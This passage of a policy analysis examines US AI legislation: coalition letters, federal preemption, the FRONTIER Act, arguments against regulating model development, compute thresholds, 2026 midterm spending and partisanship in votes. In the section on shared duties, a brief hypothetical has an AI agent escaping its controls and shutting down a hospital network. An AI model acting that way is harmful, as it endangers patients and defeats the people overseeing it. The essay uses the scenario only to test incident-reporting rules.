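No trade union or large civil rights organisation signed the September letter. Many of them had set out their own priorities two months earlier in a letter to the House Democrats' AI commission. The Leadership Conference (2026), a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organisations, led that letter, and the thirty signatories included the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of unions. Only three of the thirty also signed the September letter: Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress Action and Public Citizen. It is not publicly known whether the others refused or were never asked.

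In the July letter, civil rights protection is the foundation of AI law. Its signatories want tests for bias, limits on the collection of personal data, money for retraining workers and a right for individuals to sue. They also want Congress to write "disparate impact" liability into law, so that a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended the harm. This would help tenants, for example, who would almost always lose if they had to prove that an algorithm's developer meant to discriminate.

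This difference in priorities predates the current bills. Wang (2024), in *Game changer*, analysed congressional testimony and AI manifestos from 2023 and found sharp divisions among several groups on the technology side and the rights side. The policy analyst Lam Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, distinguishes "safetyists", who fear an existential catastrophe, from "skeptics", who consider bias, fraud and corporate concentration more pressing. The sceptics include the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology and say society can govern its spread and set the pace.

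From that point of view, a law about catastrophes can use up the little time Congress has for AI and let members claim they have dealt with the subject. Public Citizen made a similar complaint about the House draft, listing subjects it left out, including discrimination in housing and employment, consumer fraud, young people's mental health and deepfake exploitation, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*. In August, a Senate committee took up several technology bills, including privacy protections for minors, but left out civil rights. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* (2026) responded that "guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails".

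It is hard to show that frontier bills take attention from present harms. Tran argues that the quarrel itself has often stalled regulation and left people who want very little of it unopposed, but proving this would require a comparison with bills that both sides backed.

### Whether the same duties can serve both

A common reply is that groups focused on present harms and groups focused on extreme risks need the same oversight tools. Present-harm groups also distrust what companies say about their own products, and The Leadership Conference (2025) has asked for independent audits too. Tran cites SB 53 as partial common ground because it recognises extreme risks and includes whistleblower protections that both sides want.

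This reply can be tested against the FRONTIER Act's definitions. If an agent built on Alder's model escaped its controls and shut down a hospital network, Alder would probably have to report it as a loss of control, and reporting it would benefit patients whatever their view of existential risk. If a teenager died by suicide after months of conversation with Alder's chatbot, Alder would not have to report the death, because one death is far below the bill's figure of more than 50 and the case fits none of its four kinds of incident.

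Many present harms also come from companies that the law doesn't cover, such as a small firm that sells tenant-screening software and has never trained a model using anywhere near 10^26 operations. If its software approved 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of equally qualified Black applicants, an auditor would need the landlords' records to discover the disparity. An auditor checking whether Alder followed its catastrophe plan would never see those records.

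The reply therefore holds much better for institutions than for duties. Both kinds of audit need independent auditors, access to internal records and protection for employees who speak up. Congress could widen the definition of an incident to include discrimination or a single death, but it would also have to extend the law to the thousands of businesses that use AI. That would remove one of the main reasons the package appeals to moderates, which is that it burdens only a handful of rich developers.

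Preemption makes the conflict worse. Under the June draft, states could have kept enforcing civil rights, labour and privacy law, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. But California would have lost its law on disclosing training data and parts of its law on labelling AI-generated content. A frontier law of that kind would have both left gaps and removed existing protections. This objection is weaker against the July text because its preemption clause is narrower.

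### What has held the alliance together

Since 2025, these groups have united mainly around opposing preemption. The National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) contains a joint letter from May of that year against the ten-year ban, which the Senate later removed by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of preemption tried again through the annual defence bill. Another joint letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), followed in November, as did Americans for Responsible Innovation's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. The second attempt at preemption also failed.

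Comparing the lists of signatories shows how far the same organisations kept cooperating in 2026.

| Letter | Main request | Names listed | Also signed in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | No broad preemption | 30 | 11 |
| June | Reject the House draft | More than 130 | 8 |
| July | Put civil rights first | 30 | 3 |

More than half of the organisations on the September list had signed in February. Public Citizen is the only one on all four lists. The drop from more than 130 names in June to 20 organisations in September may mean that groups agree more easily on what to oppose than on what to demand. It may equally reflect how widely the organisers circulated each letter.

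The groups have also tried to agree on principles. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute helped coordinate a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI. The signatories included Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, according to TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. On 15 September, the day before the letter to the Senate, the institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The programme included Bannon, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, religious leaders and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NHPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026).

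### What could divide it

A deal on child safety could draw conservative family groups away from this position. *Inside the Massive Advocacy Blitz to Set AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Nathan Leamer of the industry-backed group Build American AI as saying that protections for children were the only way to win child-safety advocates over to preemption. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, a conservative group that did not sign in September, sounded willing to negotiate. He wanted age checks for adult websites and app stores, and told Mitchell, "We just have to make deals". Such a deal could give parents' groups much of what they want, while the catastrophic-risk groups would lose the state laws on frontier models.

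Brad Carson, whose group Public First Action campaigns for AI regulation with money from Anthropic, expects negotiators to argue over whether a law should cover only existential risks or also liability and children's chatbots, according to Hindustan Times' *The debate over AI has taken over Washington*. The September signatories wrote that further chatbot rules for children deserve attention but left them out of their minimum standards.

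Electoral politics may also pull the alliance towards the Democrats. In October, Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter, threatened "active, mobilized opposition" to candidates who wouldn't commit to safety regulation. Gold (2026) reported this as a progressive campaign in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that a month later, most of the Republicans backed by Public First's network lost their races, while the Democrats it backed won. Democrats did well nationally that year, so these results are weak evidence of what voters thought of AI rules. They could still make it harder to persuade Republican candidates that supporting such rules will help them.

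Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. This is the floor that the September signatories asked for, but it may lose the bill Obernolte's support. Democrats will hold about 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January, but most bills need 60 votes there, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

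## Opponents of rules on how models are built

Some opponents would punish people who use AI to do harm, mostly under existing laws, and leave developers largely free to build what they want. They disagree with both the companies that want one national law and the groups that want stricter state laws, all of which think a developer should have legal duties while it is still building a model.

### The case for regulating use

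The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued at length against rules on how models are built. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, notes that governments have usually regulated what people do with a technology and left its design to engineers. No single law governs how companies build computers, but someone who commits a crime with a computer is still guilty. Lawmakers also did not regulate the protocols behind websites and email, and instead held users and applications responsible for breaking the law.

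Perault, who heads AI policy at the firm, thinks the same approach would protect people better from AI. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster used a model, and a safety plan at Alder wouldn't change that. Prosecutors may need training and money to bring such cases, and a law about model development doesn't provide either. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, adds that before making any new rule, lawmakers should understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

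The firm does accept some federal rules on models. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes a short list of "AI model facts" that developers of powerful models would publish, such as who built the model, what it is for and which languages it supports. A federal office could also test models for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help with biological attacks. Alder could publish these facts without revealing anything about its own pathogen test.

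Punishing misuse works well when there is a culprit and a court can compensate the victim. It works badly for an incident like the Hugging Face breach, where no user had asked for the attack, and it is a weak remedy for a catastrophe that kills thousands.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado's test and replies that some rules are needed to produce the evidence he asks for. It distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a system, from process rules, which govern how they work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Thin evidence can justify delaying a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner. Without such a requirement, companies may avoid recording dangers, because opposing lawyers could use the documents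 in court.

This reply is a better argument for disclosure and incident reporting than for a power to suspend a model. Opponents also suspect that disclosure and reporting rules lead to suspension powers. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

### Who holds this view

Venture investors own stakes in young companies, which a16z calls "Little Tech", and fear rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Open-model developers publish their weights for anyone to download and modify, and worry about being held responsible for what others do with them. Some of these developers still favour regulation. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Goldman (2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*) that he agreed with the aim of SB 1047, the California bill that the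 governor later vetoed, but thought its drafters had misunderstood who trains models.

Trade associations mostly object to compliance costs and to differing state laws. One of them, Chamber of Progress, which describes itself as centre-left, published a 2024 campaign page titled *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The page lists fellow opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. It also quotes the Foundation for American Innovation, which called the bill's enforcement rules "chillingly vague". Two years later, Samuel Hammond of the foundation praised the FRONTIER Act, so opposition to one package does not reliably predict views on the next.

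Academic researchers tend to object to acting on speculation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. In 2024, seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the group's article did not list. Several of the seventeen later worked on California's report on frontier AI, which supports disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so they do not belong with people who want no rules for developers.

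Opponents include officials from both parties. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, signed a letter against SB 1047 that said there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. The Republican White House, which helped stop Utah's bill, is more concerned with national competition. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast.

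### Whether compute measures danger

Opponents' most technical objection is that compute thresholds measure the wrong thing. The case for using compute rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that, for a given design and training method, more compute predictably lowers a model's loss. Loss is a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. Lower loss usually goes with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or it escapes control. The link between compute and risk weakens at each step. Heim and Koessler, who defend the thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

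Better methods weaken the link further. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate how much several techniques can reduce training compute. One is distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. They suggest that regulators allow for a reduction of up to about tenfold from distillation. With the full reduction, Alder could cut its training compute from 2 × 10^26 operations to 2 × 10^25, which is below the usual US threshold but still above the European one.

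A developer can also move compute from training to use, for example by letting a model produce many answers to a question and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute can replace about 99 per cent of its training compute. Alder could then train with 2 × 10^24 operations and stay below both thresholds.

Both figures are rough, since the experiments behind them were not designed to measure savings. The extra computation also costs money every time someone uses the model, which would make a popular chatbot very expensive to run, but an attacker who needs only one good answer to a hard question might be willing to pay for it.

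Pistillo and Villalobos want to adjust thresholds to account for these savings. For instance, they would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. Such corrections would close some loopholes but make the threshold harder to calculate, and simplicity is one of its main advantages.

Investors worry instead that the threshold will catch too many companies. A speaker in a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup* calls any fixed number "a time bomb", because computers keep getting faster and ordinary developers will eventually cross it. A regulator would therefore need the power to raise the number as computing gets cheaper and to lower it as algorithms improve.

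The alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but developers can't run them until there is a model to test, which is too late to decide who must guard the weights during training. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) favors annual revenue, which shows who can afford lawyers and auditors. It mentions a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, which would exempt Alder even if its revenue grew a hundredfold.

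*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises against using general measures of company size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model. It also concludes that lawmakers should not use compute alone. If they use compute at all, it may work best as a first filter that is easy to apply, a role that Heim and Koessler also recommend.

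Defenders of thresholds think this limited role answers most of the criticism. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer runs some tests and files some paperwork, a burden that Casper and colleagues consider negligible compared with the risks. The defence is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, because they never get the closer look. The European AI Office can designate smaller models, which helps if officials learn of them in time.

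The California report's draft, published in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Some commenters called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly. Everyone who discussed thresholds admitted that they have significant flaws, and many wanted thresholds that could change over time.

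Supporters and opponents therefore disagreed less about the facts than about whether an imperfect filter is better than the alternatives. The report summarises the responses without naming anyone, so readers can't tell whether companies and campaigners took opposite sides. The respondents also chose to take part, so they are a poor sample of expert opinion.

### Duties on developers and open models

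A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model. After Alder published its weights, it could not monitor or withdraw the copies other people had made. A rule that made Alder responsible for every later modification would give it a strong reason to keep its next model closed. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation made this objection to SB 1047, saying that open developers would "assume indefinite liability" for other people's retraining.

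Jernite was concerned for public bodies, charities and groups of researchers that train models together. Their models may have few users, but scientists and regulators learn from them. a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated* adds that legal uncertainty is already discouraging open releases and pushing researchers towards Chinese models.

Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 1047, replied that the state could sue only if a developer had failed to test its model or reduce catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe then followed. Later packages address more of the objection by focusing on the developer's own plans, tests and reports, and by setting financial thresholds, such as the revenue test in SB 53, that would exempt most research groups from the heavier duties.

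Incident reporting is harder for open developers, who may never learn what happened to a copy of their model. Suspending a model also does little once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a regulator that wanted to stop an open model would have to act before release. Open developers therefore have a stronger reason than closed developers to oppose the power to suspend models, even if they accept disclosure.

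### Costs that reach small firms indirectly

A startup below the threshold has no audit to pay for, but investors argue that it can still bear part of the cost. It may build its product on a larger company's model and pay more when that company raises its prices. It may also have fewer models to choose from if compliance costs discourage new developers. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* also describes startups having to move engineers from developing a product to adapting it to a new state law.

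The first effect is probably small. If Alder, with $600 million in revenue, spent $5 million a year on audits and reports and passed all of it on to customers, it would need to raise its prices by less than 1 per cent. The engineers' time could be a serious burden under laws on hiring software or chatbots, which apply to many businesses, but not under the frontier packages.

The objection is stronger for startups that train large models themselves. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that up to 90 per cent of a model's true cost comes before the final training run, in research, data and failed attempts. A startup with few staff and little income can therefore spend enormous sums. The FRONTIER Act counts spending, so it could require such a startup to hire an auditor. A supporter of the bill could reply that a company able to spend a billion dollars on AI can afford an audit, and that having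 few customers so far does not make its model safer.

### Whether rules help China

Some opponents say that any delay to American developers helps China. a16z cites DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, as a warning of how quickly other countries can catch up. Losing the lead would matter militarily as well as commercially. A US state also can't impose an audit on a laboratory in China.

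R1 is weak evidence against the packages, though, because it appeared almost a year before SB 53 took effect. China also regulates its own developers. By February 2025, it required them to register models and label AI-generated content, according to Casper and colleagues' comparison of seven jurisdictions.

Some rules slow development more than others. Publishing a plan takes some staff time, while a long wait for government approval could delay a model by months. Some duties may even protect the American lead. Safety plans, for example, must describe how a company prevents theft of its model weights. A foreign government that stole Alder's weights would get the results of the whole training run for almost nothing.

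### The $600 billion estimate

One opponent, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this, or more than 93 per cent, is extra tax revenue. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, attributes that revenue to faster adoption of AI.

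The result therefore assumes that state laws slow the adoption of AI, that preemption would speed it up again, that faster adoption would make businesses more productive, and that the gains would become taxable income. If preemption had only half the assumed effect on adoption and revenue fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $320 billion. CCIA chose the assumptions about adoption and productivity itself, and no independent estimate supports them.

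The estimate is also a poor guide to the effects of frontier packages. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and most had nothing to do with training large models. A hospital deciding whether to buy diagnostic software is unlikely to wait because Alder must publish a safety plan. Any savings would come mainly from displacing laws on how businesses use AI, although a16z's programme would leave states free to police harmful uses. Federal revenue also excludes many of the benefits these laws are meant to provide. For example, a tenant who avoids unfair rejection benefits even if the Treasury collects nothing extra.

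### Money in the 2026 elections

Both sides used super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts but may not coordinate with candidates, to try to influence the congressional elections. Leading the Future started in August 2025 and wants light federal regulation. Public First followed a few months later and wants stricter rules.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from Federal Election Commission records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

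The table also includes later figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Some donor details come from *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) in HR NEWS, a newsletter that relays filings and press reports.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each in 2025 | Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
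| Spending, 2025–26 | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Democrats it backed | Jared Moskowitz, Ben McAdams, Jimmy Panetta | Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Valerie Foushee |
| Republicans it backed | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Cindy Hyde-Smith | Celeste Maloy |

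Public statements and filings can differ widely. Leading the Future said that its network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while HR NEWS reports that the main committee's filing listed $50.3 million. The network also includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. On the other side, Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

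Leading the Future has the better record of wins, but many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway. It did worse in competitive races. Two committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the crypto and AI industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. This count combines the two industries, so it doesn't show how AI money did on its own.

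The results also don't show what voters think of audits or compute thresholds. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes a national swing to the Democrats that reached even Texas and South Carolina, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. AI mattered in some races, but often because of data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key contests. Voters who are angry about a nearby data centre may have no opinion on whether Alder should hire an auditor.

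Bores's defeat is just as hard to interpret. Public First spent almost twice as much for him as Leading the Future spent against him, and he still lost. To isolate the effect of AI policy, a researcher would need to compare similar candidates in similar districts who differed mainly on that issue.

Some winning candidates also disagree with the people who funded them. McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. In Florida, the group spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor, and he backed state AI regulations that its donors oppose.

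## Whether support follows party lines

Super PACs on both sides of the AI dispute backed Democrats and Republicans in 2026, and the decisive fight over Utah's package was among Republicans. But California, New York and Illinois, the only three states that have enacted packages, all have Democratic governors and legislatures. This mixed pattern has three plausible explanations.

Support from both parties may last. Fear of a catastrophic accident, or a wish to know what AI companies are doing, may have little to do with the beliefs that separate Democrats from Republicans. If so, the difference between the parties should stay small even when many legislators vote no and the issue is no longer new.

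It's also possible that support was cross-party only while the issue was new. If so, the difference between parties should grow as their leaders take sides and lobbies organise.

The main division may instead lie between economic interests. Legislators would then respond mostly to the industries a bill would help or hurt. The gap between the parties would vary from bill to bill, and some members would switch sides when a bill affected a different industry.

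These explanations are hard to separate because Republicans tend to listen more to business. A bill that every business opposes will produce a party-line vote under the economic explanation too. The most useful cases are therefore those in which businesses disagree.

### Two California bills

Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) lists four sponsors for SB 1047, all Democrats. SB 53 also had only Democratic sponsors. Because many members did not vote, the table gives the party difference both among those who voted and among all members of the committee or chamber.

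| Bill and vote | Yes | No | Not voting | Difference among voters | Difference among all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, Senate committee, 16 May 2024 | 5 | 0 | 2 | Undefined (no Republican voted) | 1.00 |
| SB 1047, Senate, 21 May 2024 | 32 | 1 | 7 | Depends on who abstained | Depends on who abstained |
| SB 53, Senate, 28 May 2025 | 37 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.30 at most |
| SB 53, Assembly committee, 16 July 2025 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.57 |
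| SB 53, same committee, 11 September 2025 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| SB 53, Senate, 13 September 2025 (final) | 29 | 8 | 3 | Depends on who voted no | Depends on who voted no |

In California, a bill needs yes votes from a majority of all members, not just of those who vote. Abstaining therefore does as much to stop a bill as voting no, but doesn't put the member on record against it.

Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024) shows a Senate committee splitting by party. All five Democrats voted yes, while both Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, did not vote. Across the seven votes that LegiScan lists up to early July 2024, there were 81 yes votes, two no votes and 21 cases of a member not voting. Counting only the no votes would therefore suggest that the bill had almost no opponents. These figures exclude the final votes, which the legislature held in August after further amendments.

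The total in the Senate's 32–1 vote in May doesn't show whether support followed party lines. Democrats held 32 of the 40 seats at the time, so the vote may have split completely by party, with every Democrat voting yes, one Republican voting no and the other seven not voting. From the total alone, it's equally possible that some Republicans voted yes and some Democrats didn't vote.

SB 53 began with broader support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports a 37–0 Senate vote on an early version. Ten of the 40 senators were Republicans and three senators did not vote, so at least seven Republicans voted yes. FastDemocracy lists Jones, who had not voted on SB 1047 in committee, as voting yes in an early committee vote on SB 53.

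Support then narrowed. According to Open States' *Vote on SB 53* (2025), nine of the eleven Democrats on the Assembly committee voted yes in July. Of its four Republicans, Diane Dixon voted yes and the other three did not vote. The committee's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025) shows that by September all eleven Democrats and Dixon were in favour, while Macedo, one of the Republicans who had not voted in July, voted no.

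Two days later, the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) recorded a final vote of 29–8. At least five of the eight senators who voted no must have voted yes in May, since only three had missed that vote. The party difference among voters was at least 0.80 if Republicans cast all eight noes, but much lower if several of the eight were Democrats. The Assembly's floor vote did not completely follow party lines, since Dixon was among the 59 members in favour.

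The number of noes may have grown because support depended on the issue being new. But the Assembly also amended the bill between the two Senate votes, so senators may have objected to the new provisions rather than followed their party. California is also a poor place to look for compromise between the parties, because Democrats could pass either bill without Republican votes and had little reason to offer concessions.

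The roll calls also leave out SB 1047's most important opponent, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat who vetoed the bill after his own party wrote and passed it.

### Thirty-two earlier roll calls

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider set of votes from the years before the packages. It includes 32 state roll calls on AI bills from 2019 to 2022, mostly on final passage, with more than 1,700 individual votes. The paper compares party divisions on these bills with those on all other bills in roughly the same years.

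Their measure is a version of the Rice index, which the political scientist Stuart Rice introduced in the 1920s. Let D and R be the shares of voting Democrats and Republicans who vote yes. The Democrats' margin (the yes share minus the no share) is 2D − 1, and the Republicans' is 2R − 1. Half the distance between the two margins is |D − R|, the party difference.

The formula printed in the article instead compares the sizes of the two margins and ignores their direction. A perfect party-line vote would then score 0, because both parties would be equally united. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone reproducing the results should check.

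Parinandi and colleagues found that votes on AI were at first less partisan than other votes. By 2022, the average AI vote was more partisan than the average vote overall, and in one of their statistical models partisanship rose faster on AI than on other issues. But their sample averages only eight roll calls a year. One party-line vote among eight adds about 0.12 to that year's average, so a few controversial bills could account for much of the increase. They don't claim to know what caused the increase.

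They then separated the bills by subject. Two people read each bill and classified it as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI, prohibited discrimination or promoted equal opportunity. Colorado's rules on government use of facial recognition qualified. A Utah bill creating an AI partnership between universities and companies did not, and the researchers treated such bills as essentially about economic development.

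On consumer-protection bills, a Democrat had an estimated 99.8 per cent probability of voting yes, and a Republican 84 per cent. Conservative legislators of either party were also less likely to vote yes. On the economic-development bills, neither party nor ideology had a clear effect, though there were too few votes to reliably detect a moderate one.

A frontier package would probably count as consumer protection under these rules, because it guards the public against misuse. The estimates therefore suggest a party difference of about 0.16, with most Republicans still voting yes. But they cover only bills that reached a recorded vote, and those bills usually pass. Of the 181 AI bills the researchers identified between 2018 and 2022, only 27 became law. A majority party can stop a bill it dislikes in committee, and the data don't include that opposition.

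The study provides less information about economic interests. States with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt AI laws, which the researchers tentatively attribute to legislators' fear of seeming indifferent to jobs. This finding concerns economic conditions and doesn't show which industries wanted the laws.

### What state legislators told researchers

The survey by Jacobson and colleagues shows what some state legislators thought over much the same period as the roll-call votes. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators and received 129 responses from 44 states. About 65 per cent of the respondents were Republicans, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. Nobody from California or Texas took part.

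Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. Overall, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Given a choice between two statements, 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something that would be easy to address.

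The question closest to a safety package asked whether companies should have to assess the risks of certain AI products. Forty-five per cent of respondents supported this, again with no significant difference between parties. Only privacy legislation was more popular. Support can therefore be similar across parties but still limited, even for a fairly mild duty like this one.

Democrats and Republicans disagreed over how much power government should have. Among Democrats, 67 per cent chose formal regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans, most of whom preferred less formal oversight. Republican support for increasing the government's AI expertise and capacity was also about 31 percentage points lower. A package that combines disclosure, which both parties may accept, with a new federal office or a power to suspend models could therefore lose Republican support.

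The absence of a significant difference is weak evidence of agreement, though, because the sample contained only roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. By a simple calculation, a gap between groups of this size must be around 18 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance. The survey would probably have missed a difference of 10 or 15 points between the parties on risk assessments.

The low response rate could also bias the results, because legislators who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it and unusually willing to regulate it. The sample resembles the full population of legislators in sex, chamber and years in office, but respondents' opinions may still differ from those of other legislators.

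### When businesses disagreed

The survey can't distinguish loyalty to a party from loyalty to an industry. Jacobson and colleagues' case studies are better for this, especially those of two laws that Colorado considered a year apart.

In 2021, Colorado debated a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, including pricing by algorithm. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major exemptions. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote, with Republicans voting against it.

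The next year's bill paused new purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Six academics supported it. The only two witnesses against it represented a security industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 with little lobbying experience. Users of the technology were divided. A police chiefs' representative wanted the pause, while another law enforcement body emphasised the benefits for public safety. The bill passed with votes from both parties, including some from vocal opponents of the insurance bill.

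The facial recognition law won more Republican support than the insurance law, although it was the stronger measure and would usually be expected to win less. It stopped purchases outright, while the insurance law relied on companies to test and report on themselves. This fits the economic explanation well, because established businesses were united against the insurance bill and divided or absent on the facial recognition bill.

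The comparison is imperfect, however, because the bills differed in several ways, any of which could have changed votes. The insurance debate concentrated on racial discrimination, already a partisan subject, while the facial recognition debate also covered privacy and schools. The facial recognition bill restrained the state rather than private companies, which may appeal to Republicans who distrust government surveillance.

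In Idaho, the companies that insure bail wanted to regulate the algorithms that judges can use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. These companies lose business if more defendants go free without paying bail. Greg Chaney, a Republican, sponsored a 2019 bill on the algorithms, which the head of the companies' trade association helped to draft. The state's criminal defence lawyers opposed the bill, arguing that money bail was already unfair and that algorithmic bias was only a theoretical problem.

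Chaney's original bill required proof that the algorithms were free of bias. After a narrow committee vote, he dropped that disputed requirement but still required the algorithms' records to be open to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. The amended bill passed unanimously. A business that stood to gain from the change had helped him.

In 2019 the Illinois legislature passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. A 2021 amendment made some employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. One Republican defended the amendment as a minimal burden, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

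Jacobson and colleagues suggest that early agreement may have been a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a mild rule to prevent a stronger one, while Democrats may accept it as a first step towards the stronger one. If this applies to frontier packages, agreement on a published safety plan would be weak evidence of how the same members would vote on a power to stop a release.

These studies overlap, so they don't independently confirm the same trend. For example, Colorado's facial recognition law appears both in the case studies and among the bills that Parinandi and colleagues analysed.

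### Local officials after ChatGPT

Party division among local officials narrowed after ChatGPT brought AI to public attention in November 2022. It should have widened if party division grows as an issue ages. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, and asked whether government should regulate AI.

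| Officials who agreed | 2022 | 2023 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 |
| Gap between the parties | 32 points | 16 points | −16 |

Democrats remained more supportive, but a majority of Republicans now favoured regulation as well. The gap halved within about a year.

This result counts against a simple version of the novelty explanation, in which the parties grow steadily more divided over time. A defender of that explanation could reply that ChatGPT made the issue new again, because officials who had thought of AI as software for hiring or policing suddenly faced something unfamiliar, and their parties had not yet told them how to respond. Researchers would need to repeat the question in later surveys to tell whether the support is durable or due to this novelty.

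In the two surveys combined, 72 per cent of officials thought that regulation ensuring safe, robust and fair AI systems would benefit the country, and 52 per cent thought the same of auditing hiring systems for bias. Democrats favoured both more than Republicans did. The parties differed much less over what they expected AI to do, so a Republican and a Democrat could have the same concern but disagree about how to address it.

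The question on safe, robust and fair systems covers both catastrophic failures and discrimination, and the parties may well divide differently on the two. A Republican who wanted tests for dangerous capabilities but no rules on bias could not have said so in answering it. Local officials also have little to do with frontier developers, and 57 per cent thought it unlikely that their governments would make AI decisions in the next few years. Their answers are therefore closer to informed public opinion than to a legislator's vote.

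### Public comments on the AI Action Plan

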